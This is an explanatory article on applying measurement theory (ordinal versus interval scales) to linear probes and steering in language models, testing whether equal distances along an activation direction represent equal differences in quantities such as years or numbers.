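# Testing whether equal distances along an activation direction stand for equal differences in a quantity

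## Order, equal intervals and what a probe shows

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, computing long lists of numbers along the way. To find out whether those lists represent a quantity, such as a year, a distance or a price, researchers often look for a straight line through the space of possible lists along which the quantity increases. Equal differences in the quantity may not correspond to equal lengths of that line. For example, sentences about 1900, 1910 and 1920 may fall along it in the right order while one ten-year gap covers much more of the line than the other. Measurement theory, which developed around physics and psychology, includes an exact account of the difference between correct order and correct spacing, and most of that account applies to neural networks unchanged.

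### From text to a line

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as its input. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction is a fixed line through that space.

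To test whether a model has a "birth year" direction, a researcher might take a few thousand well-known people, feed the model a sentence naming each one, and save the activation at the last token of the name in a middle layer. They then fit a linear probe, which is a linear regression that predicts the birth year from the activation. The regression finds a vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and a constant c that bring w·a + c as close as possible to the birth year of the person whose activation is a. The direction of w is the candidate direction, and an activation's position is its perpendicular projection onto the line along w. Ada Lovelace (born 1815) should fall below Alan Turing (born 1912).

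Unlike fitting a probe, steering changes the model's activations as it runs. The experimenter adds a vector to an activation or replaces it, and the later layers compute from the altered version. For example, one might move Turing's activation towards the late end of the birth-year line and check whether the model gives a later year of birth. If it does, the later layers respond to movement along that line. A probe alone cannot establish this, because a regression can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses.

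Accurate predictions for people outside the fitting data show that the information is present and that position approximately rises with the year. They show less about spacing than one might expect. The regression selects, from all the lines in a space of several thousand dimensions, the one on which the years are as close to evenly spaced as possible, so some of the evenness comes from the fitting.

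### Ordinal and interval scales

The usual terms for describing spacing on a scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the types differ in which transformations can be applied to the numbers without losing empirical information. Nominal numbers are labels, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one relabelling preserves the information. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number. The argument about directions concerns the other two types, ordinal and interval.

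An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same difference in hardness as the step from 8 to 9. Applying an increasing function to the values of an ordinal scale preserves their order but can change which of two gaps is larger, so the scale can't be used to compare gaps. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, number the European grades of sparkling wine by their maximum sugar content: 6 for extra brut, 12 for brut, 17 for extra dry, and so on. Squaring these numbers gives 36, 144 and 289, which keeps the order. But the gap from extra brut to brut is larger than the gap from brut to extra dry before squaring (6 against 5) and smaller afterward (108 against 145).

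The only transformations allowed on an interval scale have the form ax + b, with a greater than 0. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios of differences also stay the same, because subtracting one transformed reading from another cancels b, and dividing one difference by another cancels a. Ratios of the readings themselves can change (20 is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50).

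Two models could place the birth years 1900, 1910 and 1920 at different average positions along the birth-year direction, with the first model placing them at 0, 1 and 2 and the second at 0, 1.7 and 2. Both placements keep the order, but only the first keeps the intervals equal. In the second, the gap for the earlier decade is more than five times the gap for the later one. No choice of a and b turns the first placement into the second, because sending 0 to 0 forces b = 0 and sending 2 to 2 forces a = 1, which leaves the middle point at 1 instead of moving it to 1.7. Yet a straight line fitted to the second placement accounts for 86 per cent of the variance in position, which many people would take as good support for a linear code.

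Many claims we might make about a direction require an interval scale. Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales far too weak to be useful for measurement. They give the example of a derivative, which changes when one admissible set of numbers is replaced by another. The number of years per unit of distance along a direction is a derivative, so it has no fixed meaning if the positions are only ordinal.

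It is debatable how much this matters in practice. Stevens also derived rules about statistics from the scale types, such as not averaging ordinal numbers, and researchers have disputed those rules for decades. Ferrante and colleagues tested the effect on the scores that researchers use to compare search engines, most of which are not interval scales. They replaced the scores with interval-scaled versions built from ranks and reran the significance tests. On average, this changed a quarter of the conclusions about which systems differed. Work on AI has mostly not addressed the question. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that evaluations of AI systems rarely engage with measurement theory at all.

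### Ordering the gaps

To learn that two gaps are equal, one has to observe something about the gaps. For lengths, one can lay rods end to end. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement always depends on some such way of joining things, and that psychology had none. In 1860 Gustav Fechner had tried to measure sensation without one. He took the just noticeable difference between two stimuli as a unit of sensation, counted these units, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, point out that Fechner treated successive just noticeable differences as equal steps without any evidence that they were. Someone who has only a probe, and reads equal distances along its direction as equal differences in birth year, also assumes equal steps without evidence.

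Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, found a way around Campbell's objection. In their example, a person who has a toaster and a floor waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. If the person trades the toaster, the step in value from toaster to waffle iron is at least as great as the step from waxer to blender. A long enough series of such choices puts all the gaps in order of size, without anyone having to give a number or join two appliances together.

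Their theory starts from a set of items, an ordering of the items, and an ordering of pairs of items by how far apart they are. Such a system is a difference structure if it satisfies eleven axioms, which come to this:

- Any two items admit of comparison, and so do any two pairs, and both kinds of comparison are transitive.
- The gap from x to y is the same as the gap from y to x, and swapping an item for one that ties with it changes nothing.
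- If y lies between x and z, the gap from x to y is smaller than the gap from x to z.
- Gaps add up. If one stretch has two parts, and each is no larger than the matching part of another stretch, the first stretch as a whole is no larger than the second.
- Any two items have a midpoint in the set. And if one gap is smaller than another, some item inside the larger gap already marks off a piece at least as big as the smaller one.
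- No gap is infinitely small beside another. However small a gap is, so long as it is not zero, one can cut any larger gap into finitely many equal steps that are no bigger than it. (This is the Archimedean axiom.)

Suppes and Winet prove from their axioms that every item can be given a number so that the order of the numbers matches the order of the items and the sizes of the differences match the ordering of the gaps. They also prove that any two such assignments differ only by a transformation ax + b, with a greater than 0. So enough comparisons of the form "this gap is no bigger than that one" give an interval scale. Order alone does not, because Suppes and Zinnes's *Basic Measurement Theory* proves that any increasing function turns one order-preserving assignment into another, and in general two such assignments need not be related in any stricter way.

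The uniqueness result is useful for the birth-year direction because the calendar already orders the gaps between years. If positions along the direction order those gaps in the same way, across a rich enough set of years, then position must equal a times the year plus b, for some constants a and b. Comparing many pairs of gaps to see which is wider therefore tests for a straight-line relation. Comparing the model's responses to equal steps from different starting points extends the same idea from where the activations fall to how the model uses them.

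The standard modern treatment, chapter 4 of *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), also covers signed gaps, which distinguish going up from going down. Luce and Suppes single out one of its axioms, which can be illustrated with years. If the step from 1900 to 1920 is at least as large as the step from 1800 to 1820, and the step from 1920 to 1950 is at least as large as the step from 1820 to 1850, then the step from 1900 to 1950 must be at least as large as the step from 1800 to 1850. This is trivial for calendar years, but comparisons derived from a model's behaviour could violate the axiom. If they did so beyond what noise would explain, no assignment of numbers could represent those comparisons as differences.

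The midpoint axiom requires infinitely many items, but a real experiment uses a finite list of years. *Basic Measurement Theory* gives a finite version, in which neighbouring items must all be equally far apart. According to the same chapter, people who build scales from midpoint judgements seldom make an obvious check. Suppose 1910 is judged midway between 1900 and 1920, 1920 midway between 1910 and 1930, and 1930 midway between 1920 and 1940. Then 1920 should also be judged midway between 1900 and 1940. Without this check, there is no real guarantee that the result is a scale.

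Finite lists have two other drawbacks. Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that no simple finite list of axioms picks out all the finite sets of gap comparisons that numbers can represent, so passing a handful of consistency checks does not show that such numbers exist. Even when they do exist, the comparisons may not fix their spacing. Suppose the first of the three birth years is set at 0 and the last at 2. If we know only that the first gap is larger, the middle year can be anywhere strictly between 1 and 2, but if we know the gaps are equal, it must be 1. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) addresses how many such equalities are needed to fix the spacing of a longer list.

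### An interval scale for which variable?

Suppose a model places towns of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 people at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a "population" direction. These positions form an interval scale for the logarithm of population but only an ordinal scale for population itself, since gaps of 90,000 and 900,000 people have the same length. Stevens later used the name "log-interval scale" for such cases, where one may raise the numbers to a positive power and multiply them by a positive constant. Luce and Suppes observe that this is another way of writing an ordinary interval scale, because taking logarithms turns those operations into ax + b.

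The variable in an interval claim therefore has to be specified before anyone looks at the spacing, because any code that keeps the order is an interval scale for some variable. If position is an increasing function f of the year, then equal distances along the direction stand for equal differences in f(year), whatever f is. The claim that the birth-year direction has interval structure is empty unless the variable is specified, for example as the year or the logarithm of the number of years before the present. An experiment has to distinguish these codes from each other and from other rivals.

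Thermometers raised the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. Mercury and other fluids do not expand in proportion to one another as they warm, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands uniformly until people chose one as the standard. Realists about measurement hold instead that equal differences in temperature exist whichever instrument one uses. That dispute does not need to be settled here, because the calendar and the census establish what equal differences in year or population are.

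Naming the variable does not guarantee that the data can distinguish it from similar ones, such as its logarithm. Between 1800 and 2000, the logarithm of the year is almost a linear function of the year, so on a logarithmic code the nineteenth century would be only about 5 per cent longer than the twentieth. Birth years in that range can hardly separate a linear code from a logarithmic one. Town populations separate them easily because they differ by factors of a hundred or more.

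### Changing the coordinates

The numbers in an activation also depend on the choice of coordinates. Analysts often rescale each coordinate to a common spread before fitting a probe. In principle, one could also replace every activation a at a layer with Ma + k, where M is an invertible matrix and k is a fixed vector, and have the next step of the computation undo the change. This is called an invertible affine change, and it would leave the model's outputs unchanged. If a finding about spacing disappears under such a change, it reflects the choice of coordinates rather than the model.

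The change preserves the ratio of any two distances along a single line. Points on a line have the form a₀ + tv, where v is a vector along the line and t gives the point's position along it. After the change they become (Ma₀ + k) + tMv, which is again a line, with the same values of t. The distance between two points was the difference in their t multiplied by the length of v, and it is now that difference multiplied by the length of Mv. Every distance along the line has therefore changed by the same factor.

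M can stretch different directions by different factors. If it stretches the second coordinate tenfold and leaves the first unchanged, equal steps along the two axes become steps with lengths in the ratio 1 to 10. A finding that death years take up twice as much space as birth years in a model's activations therefore describes the coordinates, and a separate argument is needed for why these coordinates are the right ones.

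Even along one line, the guarantee covers only points that lie on it. Steering a single activation by different amounts along v produces such points. The activations of real people scatter around the direction, so their positions are found by projecting them onto it at right angles, which most affine changes do not preserve. Suppose the activations for 1900, 1910 and 1920 are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the direction is the first axis. The positions are then 0, 1 and 2. Changing every point (x, y) to (x + 0.7y, y) is invertible and leaves the first axis where it was, but the activations become (0, 0), (1.7, 1) and (2, 0), and the positions become 0, 1.7 and 2.

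The probe still makes the same predictions in the new coordinates if we rewrite its weights to match. The first number minus 0.7 times the second still gives 0, 1 and 2. The weights that read the year therefore transform differently from the vector that steers it. Both pointed along the first axis in the original coordinates, but only the steering vector does in the new ones.

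## Stating the rival scales and what each predicts

Before taking any data, an experimenter can name the variable, write each candidate scale as a formula, work out what it predicts, and state which results would count against it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, did this for numbers, durations and distances. The published plan contained three formulas for the distance between two activations and a rule for choosing among them. The logarithmic formula had to beat the linear one on two measures of fit, at nine or more of the later layers, for at least two of the three kinds of quantity. Cacioli also listed results that would count as refutations. For example, if pushing activations along the direction had no effect, the spacing would be a by-product that the model does not use.

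A plan also shows what an experimenter left undone. Cacioli promised to repeat the experiment in a single unit if "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had dissimilar activations. They did, but Cacioli never repeated the experiment, and concedes that the models may therefore have failed to convert units rather than to compare durations.

### The rivals

Let x be the value that an input expresses, such as the birth year 1912, and let g(x) be the average position of the activations for inputs with that value. The function g is the encoding curve, and measuring it involves no steering. Three of the rivals are formulas for g, in which a (greater than 0) and b only set the unit and the zero:

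- Even spacing in the value: g(x) = ax + b.
- Even spacing in the logarithm: g(x) = a log x + b. Every doubling of x covers the same distance.
- A power law: g(x) = ax^β + b, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the spacing is even, at β = 1/2 it follows the square root, and as β shrinks towards 0 it approaches logarithmic spacing.

Any fixed, increasing g is an interval scale for some variable, so a direction has order without stable spacing only if g changes from one context to another. Suppose the gap from 1900 to 1910 is five times as large as the gap from 1910 to 1920 in one sentence template and half as large in another. If noise can't explain the difference, the direction preserves only the order of the years.

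Under the discrete-states hypothesis, each value has its own region of activation space, and positions between regions have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found this for the days of the week. The regions can be spaced in any way, including perfectly evenly, so g cannot rule out this hypothesis.

A digit-by-digit code stores the digits of 1912 separately, as in the work of Levy and Geva that Cacioli discusses, where each digit has its own circle. A probe might still find nearly evenly spaced positions by weighting the digits as thousands, hundreds, tens and units and combining them. One sign of a digit code is that numbers resemble each other more when they share more digits, so 1900 should resemble 1990, which differs from it in one digit, more than 1899, which differs in three.

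### From the encoding curve to the response curve

Steering gives a second curve. The response curve r takes a position p, set by intervention, to the value that the model then expresses. The two curves are linked under two assumptions. One is that the model answers correctly on unedited inputs, so that an input expressing x gets the answer x. The other is that the answer depends on the activation only through its position. An unedited input with value x has position g(x), and the answer at that position is r(g(x)). Since the answer is also x,

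r(g(x)) = x

for every x in the range. In other words, r is the inverse of g.

If g(x) = ax + b, then r(p) = (p − b)/a, which is a straight line. If g(x) = log₁₀ x, the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 have positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r(p) = 10^p. The response curve is exponential, so equal steps along the direction multiply the answer by equal factors. If g is a power law, g(x) = ax^β + b, then r(p) = ((p − b)/a)^(1/β), so a square-root code (β = 1/2) has a quadratic response curve. Steering that works perfectly on a logarithmic code can produce a strongly bent response curve, so such a curve does not by itself suggest that the intervention damaged something.

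By the same reasoning, correct answers reveal nothing about the code, because later layers that answer correctly have undone g, whatever it is. Psychologists who study the perception of time have the same problem. Ren, Allenmark and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic encoding of ensemble time intervals*, note that people judging a duration may convert their internal scale back to the objective one before they respond. To get around this, they had people quickly and intuitively average sets of intervals, chosen so that the arithmetic mean (the sum divided by the count) differed from the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product).

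In an older method, people judge whether a time interval is closer to a short reference or a long one, and the experimenter finds the interval at which they are most unsure. A linear scale with constant errors predicts that this interval will be the arithmetic mean of the two references, while a logarithmic scale predicts the geometric mean. But *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* notes that a linear scale also predicts the geometric mean if people compare ratios, and that the measured points fall anywhere between the two means and sometimes below both. A language model's answer when asked for the middle of two values would be just as hard to interpret. Steering allows a more direct test, in which the experimenter moves the activation to the position halfway between g(x₁) and g(x₂) and records the model's answer.

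### What the derivation assumes

The equation is easy to adjust for the model's mistakes. If the model's average answer to unedited inputs with value x is h(x), then r(g(x)) should equal h(x). The experimenter therefore also has to record the model's answers to unedited inputs, with the same prompts, layer and token position as in the steering runs.

The assumption that only position matters is much stronger. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studies how Llama 2-7b represents the release years of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The activations lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and linear probes can read many functions of the year from it, some more precisely than the year itself. A push along one straight direction might change one of these functions and leave the rest unchanged, and later layers might use any of them.

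A model's answer may also depend on variables other than the one in the hypothesis. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that when models judge whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explain their behaviour better than conversion to metres does. An experimenter who had assumed a single "length" direction would have been testing the wrong variable. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6, the true difference in log length accounted for 2 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference, while the signs of the two cues accounted for 76 per cent. Steering along subspaces aligned with the cues also shifted the answers.

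The scatter of unedited activations provides a check that takes little compute. Suppose the activations for people born in 1912 lie as far apart along the direction as the averages for 1902 and 1922, but the model answers 1912 for all of them. Then position along the direction cannot determine the answer by itself. If it did, activations that far apart would produce different years.

The equation constrains r only at positions that real inputs reach. It does not constrain r beyond the ends of the range, or between two values if no input falls between them, so discrete states need a separate test.

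### When the two curves disagree

After measuring both curves, the experimenter can plot r(g(x)) against x and check whether the points lie on the diagonal. Departures from the diagonal have different causes, and they are easier to interpret if the experimenter has listed those causes beforehand.

The points may lie on a line that is too shallow. For example, the model might answer 1932 when we move Alan Turing's activation from the position for 1912 to the position for 1962. The answer has then moved only 40 per cent of the way, as we would expect if other parts of the activation, or other tokens, still carry the original year. In that case, moving the activation of someone born in 1850 to the same final position would give a different answer.

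The points may instead follow a curve. Suppose the measured g is logarithmic from 1 to 1,000, but the response curve is a straight line from 1 at position 0 to 1,000 at position 3. At position 1, where g places the number 10, the model would output 334. The later layers would then be responding to something other than the logarithmic position, perhaps another feature that the steering vector also changes, and the model would not be using the spacing that the probe measured.

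A flat response curve, in which the answer stays at its starting value, suggests that the later layers do not use the direction, even if the encoding curve is regular. Cacioli saw something close to this in Llama's later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. If the points match at known values but the answer barely changes around each value and jumps between them, discrete states are the better hypothesis.

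Agreement is informative because the experimenter measures g and r separately. Finding both a logarithmic encoding curve and an exponential response curve, from several starting points, is much better evidence for a logarithmic code than finding either curve alone.

### Choosing values that can separate the rivals

The point halfway between the positions for 1900 and 2000 stands for 1950 if the code is evenly spaced, and for √(1900 × 2000), or about 1949.4, if it is logarithmic. If single answers scatter with a standard deviation of 5 years, it would take about 550 independent answers to make that gap three standard errors wide, and a bias of one year would still be larger than the gap. For 1 and 1,000, the two predictions are 500.5 and 31.6, so a handful of answers would be enough to distinguish the codes.

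The midpoints predicted by the linear and logarithmic scales move further apart as the ratio between the ends of the range grows. If the larger value is k times the smaller, the midpoints differ by (√k − 1)/(2(√k + 1)) of the range. That is 0.6 per cent for a range of 1900 to 2000, 9 per cent when k = 2, 26 per cent when k = 10 and 47 per cent when k = 1,000. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) suggest that narrow ranges may account for some reports of linear codes.

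A good fit to one scale doesn't rule out the others. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers with an R² above 0.998, but the researchers chose the logarithm as the target. A fair comparison requires fitting every rival scale to the same data over a range where their predictions differ.

Testing for a power law requires the widest range of values. Between 1 and 1,000, a square-root code has its midpoint at 266, which is easy to distinguish from the linear midpoint of 500.5 and the logarithmic midpoint of 31.6. With β = 0.01, the value from Cacioli's fits for numbers, the midpoint is 33.6, so the code is practically logarithmic. AlQuabeh and colleagues used values near successive powers of ten, which make the exponent easy to read from the gaps between them. Each gap is ten times the previous one under even spacing, 10^β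 times under a power law (about 3.2 times for a square root), and the same size under a logarithmic code. Shrinking gaps suggest a code more compressed than a logarithmic one.

A wide range has its own drawback, because larger numbers have more digits. The number of digits is a coarse logarithm, so a model that encoded only a number's length would appear to have a logarithmic code. In some models a longer number also takes more tokens. Using only the numbers from 100 to 999 avoids this, since they all have three digits. The two scales still predict different midpoints over that range, 549.5 for an evenly spaced code and about 316 for a logarithmic one.

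### Years before and after a reference point

For calendar years, a more plausible rival than the logarithm of the year is the logarithm of the distance from the present. For years before a reference year R, this code is g(x) = −a log(R − x) + b. Its response curve is R minus an exponential that shrinks as position increases, so each equal step removes the same fraction of the time remaining until R. If R is 2025, then 1900 is 125 years away and 2000 is 25 years away. The geometric mean of 125 and 25 is 55.9, which puts the midpoint at about 1969. The century that could not separate a linear code from a logarithmic one separates a linear code from this one by 19 years. (The range has to be near R. For 1500 and 1600 the midpoint would be 1552.6 instead of 1550.)

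*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two years occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. If no year is special, there is no reason for the spacing to tighten away from the present. But the paper's theory still predicts some unevenness along a single axis, because the largest component of the representation is a sine wave across the chosen years, which crowds them together at both ends. If co-occurrence falls slowly with the interval, compared with the length of the range, the point a quarter of the way along that axis from 1900 to 2000 would be 1933, not 1925, although the midpoint would still be 1950. If it falls faster, the sine turns back before the ends and the outermost years are out of order. A linear probe can correct most of this unevenness by combining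 several components. Changing the range also distinguishes this crowding from that of a reference-year code, because only this crowding moves with the ends of the range.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In eight of the models, a formula based on log distance from the present, taken as 2025, predicted the ratings better than the plain logarithm of the year. For GPT-4o, one of the eight, R² was 0.54 against 0.45. They did not test even spacing, but the plain logarithm is nearly linear over those thousand years, so it can serve as a rough substitute. Ratings are not positions along a direction, so this result is a reason to test log distance from the present as a rival scale, but it does not show whether that scale is right.

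Someone testing this code has to choose R in advance. Li and colleagues used 2025 throughout, but their separate estimates of R for five models ranged from 2010 to 2024. Over that range, the predicted midpoint of 1900 and 2000 moves only from about 1977 to 1969, so the test does not require an exact R.

It matters which "present" the model uses. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two ways. The first was the year at which a model stops continuing "In [year] there" with a past-tense verb. Over 13 models without instruction training, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The second was the model's answer when asked for the current year, which models learn to state consistently only in later training. In a small model trained to use a current year stated in the prompt, stating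 one changed the answer in 94.6 per cent of 351 cases but changed the tense-based year in only 1.7 per cent. A further test would be to tell the model that it is 2005. The midpoint should move from 1969 to 1982 if the code counts from the stated year, and stay at 1969 if it counts from the tense-based year.

Keeping all the test years on one side of R is safest. In several models, the neurons that Li and colleagues found to respond more to years than to plain numbers are, on average, least active near the present and more active for years further away in either direction. A direction built from these neurons would put 2015 and 2035 in the same place, so it would not even preserve the order of the years. The past and the future may also need different constants. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judgements of similarity to the present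 drop more steeply over the next 50 years than over the last 50.

### The predictions side by side

The table applies when the provisos above hold. The power-law row uses β = 1/2, and the reference-year row uses R = 2025 and years before R. The repeated-step column shows the result of applying the step that turns 10 into 20 at 100. In the reference-year row, the step turns 1900 into 1910 and is applied at 1980.

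| Rival | Spacing of positions | Response curve | Same step from another start | Midpoint | Between known values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even in the value | Equal for equal differences | Straight line | 100 becomes 110 | 500.5 for 1 and 1,000; 1950 for 1900 and 2000 | Answer changes steadily |
| Even in the logarithm | Equal for equal ratios | Exponential | 100 becomes 200 | 31.6; 1949.4 | Answer changes smoothly, by equal factors |
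| Power law | Tightens as values grow, less than for a logarithm | Rises as a square | 100 becomes 128 | 266; 1949.7 | Answer changes smoothly |
| Logarithm of distance from a reference year | Widens towards the reference year | Rises steeply, then levels off towards the reference year | 1980 becomes 1983.6 | 1969 for 1900 and 2000 | Answer changes smoothly |
| Order only | Ratios of gaps differ between contexts | Rises, with a shape that differs between contexts | No stable relation | Differs between contexts | Answer stays in order, at no fixed rate |
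| Discrete states | Any | Staircase | Depends on whether the step crosses a boundary | A known value, with a jump nearby | Flat near each value, with a sudden change between |
| Digit by digit | May look even overall, with irregularities where several digits change | Irregular, with jumps of tens or hundreds | Depends on the digits at the start | May mix digits from both numbers | Single digits change out of turn |

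## Fitting the direction without assuming the spacing

The encoding curve g gives positions along a direction, so the experimenter has to choose a direction before measuring the curve. Most methods of finding a direction use the quantity's values, and some can produce perfectly even spacing from activations that contain no number line.

### What each method builds in

Suppose a model's average activations for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are all the same distance from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Then 1 is as close to 1,000 as it is to 10, so any number line that a method finds must come from the method itself.

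Regression on the value fits the tetrahedron perfectly and puts the four numbers at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Regression on the logarithm also fits perfectly and puts them at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Regression on the rank puts them at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like a logarithmic code only because the experimenter listed powers of ten. With consecutive whole numbers, regression on the rank would appear to show even spacing in the value.

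One-component partial least squares picks the direction along which position has the greatest covariance with the value. This direction is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its value minus the average value. The average of the four numbers is 277.75, so the multipliers are −276.75, −267.75, −177.75 and 722.25. On the tetrahedron, the positions are exactly proportional to these multipliers. The gaps between them are therefore in the ratio 9 to 90 to 900, so equal distances again stand for equal differences in the value.

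A difference of means uses much less of the labelling. The experimenter subtracts the average activation of a low group from that of a high group and uses the result as the direction. This is the same calculation as partial least squares with a target of 0 for the low group and 1 for the high group. If the groups are 1 and 1,000, the method guarantees that those two numbers are separated, but it doesn't constrain where 10 and 100 fall. On the tetrahedron, both fall exactly halfway, which shows that the four numbers don't lie along a number line.

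Principal component analysis does not use the values. It finds the direction along which the activations spread out most. On the tetrahedron, no single direction has the most spread. On real activations, the direction it finds may have little to do with the quantity. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, tested three companies' models for turning a text into a single vector. Linear regression recovered decimals between 0 and 1 almost perfectly, but the first principal component accounted for only 3 to 29 per cent of the variance. For a mixture of positive and negative integers, that component encoded the sign. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that the first several components grouped the names in a dataset by type (one dataset mixed songs, films and books). Even when the first component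 follows the quantity, it can place the values closer together at both ends, as in the sine wave that Karkada and colleagues derived for calendar years.

### Why a perfect fit is no evidence of spacing

The tetrahedron is an extreme case because its points are all equally far apart, but regression has the same freedom with almost any small set of averages. Let m₁, …, mₙ be the average activations for n values, in a space of d dimensions. They are affinely independent if the n − 1 differences m₂ − m₁, …, mₙ − m₁ are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four points are affinely independent if they don't lie in one plane. At most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so at most d + 1 averages can be affinely independent.

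If the averages are affinely independent, then for any positions t₁, …, tₙ whatsoever there are weights w and a constant c with

w·mᵢ + c = tᵢ for every i.

To prove it, subtract the first equation from each of the others. This leaves n − 1 equations in the d unknown weights:

w·(mᵢ − m₁) = tᵢ − t₁, for i = 2, …, n.

Because the differences on the left are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any numbers on the right. Setting c = t₁ − w·m₁ then satisfies the first equation too. Dividing these positions by the length of w turns them into distances along the direction, which changes the unit but not the relative spacing.

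In a small example, the birth years 1900, 1910 and 1920 are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Weights of (1, 0) put them at 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (1, 0.7) put them at 0, 1.7 and 2, and weights of (1, −0.9) put them at 0, 0.1 and 2. Weights of (1, 4) put them out of order, at 0, 5 and 2.

Points are normally affinely independent, because only an exact coincidence would place them in a flat space with fewer dimensions than their number allows. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and many experiments use a few dozen values. With 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, Cacioli got an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so the fit could not be used to choose a layer. Placing 26 averages along a direction takes 25 equations, which leaves a 4,071-dimensional family of weight vectors that all fit perfectly. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for long weight vectors, picks one vector from such a family. Some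 spacings incur a larger penalty than others, but if the penalty is weighted lightly, ridge regression can still come close to any spacing.

Large datasets can still have this problem. Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. These figures have at most about 3,000 different years of death, and activations in the largest model, Llama-2-70b, have 8,192 dimensions, so the average activations for the years could still be affinely independent. The scatter of individuals around each average constrains the probe, because weights that give the averages an unnatural spacing usually also amplify that scatter, which increases the error.

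### Leaving values out of the fit

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge regressions to the activations of the Llama-2 models at the last token of a name. For Llama-2-70b, R² on unseen names was 0.91 for the latitude and longitude of places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. They also explained how such results could mislead. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country that only marks whether a place is in it. A probe could multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add the results, which would put every city at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels. Testing on unseen cities would not expose this, because other cities in the same countries were in the training data.

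Gurnee and Tegmark therefore refitted the probes with whole countries, centuries or decades missing. For each name, they measured error as the share of names whose predictions fell closer to its true location or date than its own prediction did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70b, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a century of deaths barely changed it (0.115 to 0.119), and leaving out a decade of releases raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features and that the probe memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones. The spacing depends on that conversion, so their experiment supports order much more than it supports equal intervals.

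The same test works for numbers. If each number from 1 to 10 has its own independent direction, a ridge probe fitted without 2 has no information about 2's direction, so it predicts 5.9 for 2, the average of the other nine numbers. A probe fitted on some of the activations for 2 would predict the rest correctly. The experimenter therefore has to remove every activation for a held-out value, not a random sample of activations.

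Predicting values between the fitted ones is still not enough, because if the activations follow a smooth curve through several dimensions, a linear probe may predict the value, its logarithm and its square root about equally well there. These targets have to be compared on the same held-out values, with errors in a common unit. Overestimating the base-10 logarithm by 0.1 means overestimating the value by 2.6 at 10 and by 259 at 1,000, so the target that fits best may depend on whether one measures absolute or relative errors. It is safest to report both.

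Extrapolation distinguishes the targets more clearly. Suppose the code is a single logarithmic line and we fit one probe for the value and one for its logarithm, using only 10 and 100. At 1,000, the value probe predicts 190, while the logarithm probe is exactly right. If the code is evenly spaced instead, the value probe is right and the logarithm probe predicts a trillion. Failures to extrapolate can have other causes, though, because larger numbers have more digits and may take more tokens. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, where only the notation changed between training and testing, a probe trained on ordinary numerals had an R² of only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals.

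Another remedy is to use fewer dimensions than there are values. Projecting the activations onto their first ten principal components, which does not use the labels, leaves a probe with eleven numbers to adjust, too few to place a hundred averages at arbitrary positions. Modell recommends this reduction when examples are scarce, but the discarded components may carry some information about the quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark found that as they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R² did. They infer that a probe needs extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into real places and dates.

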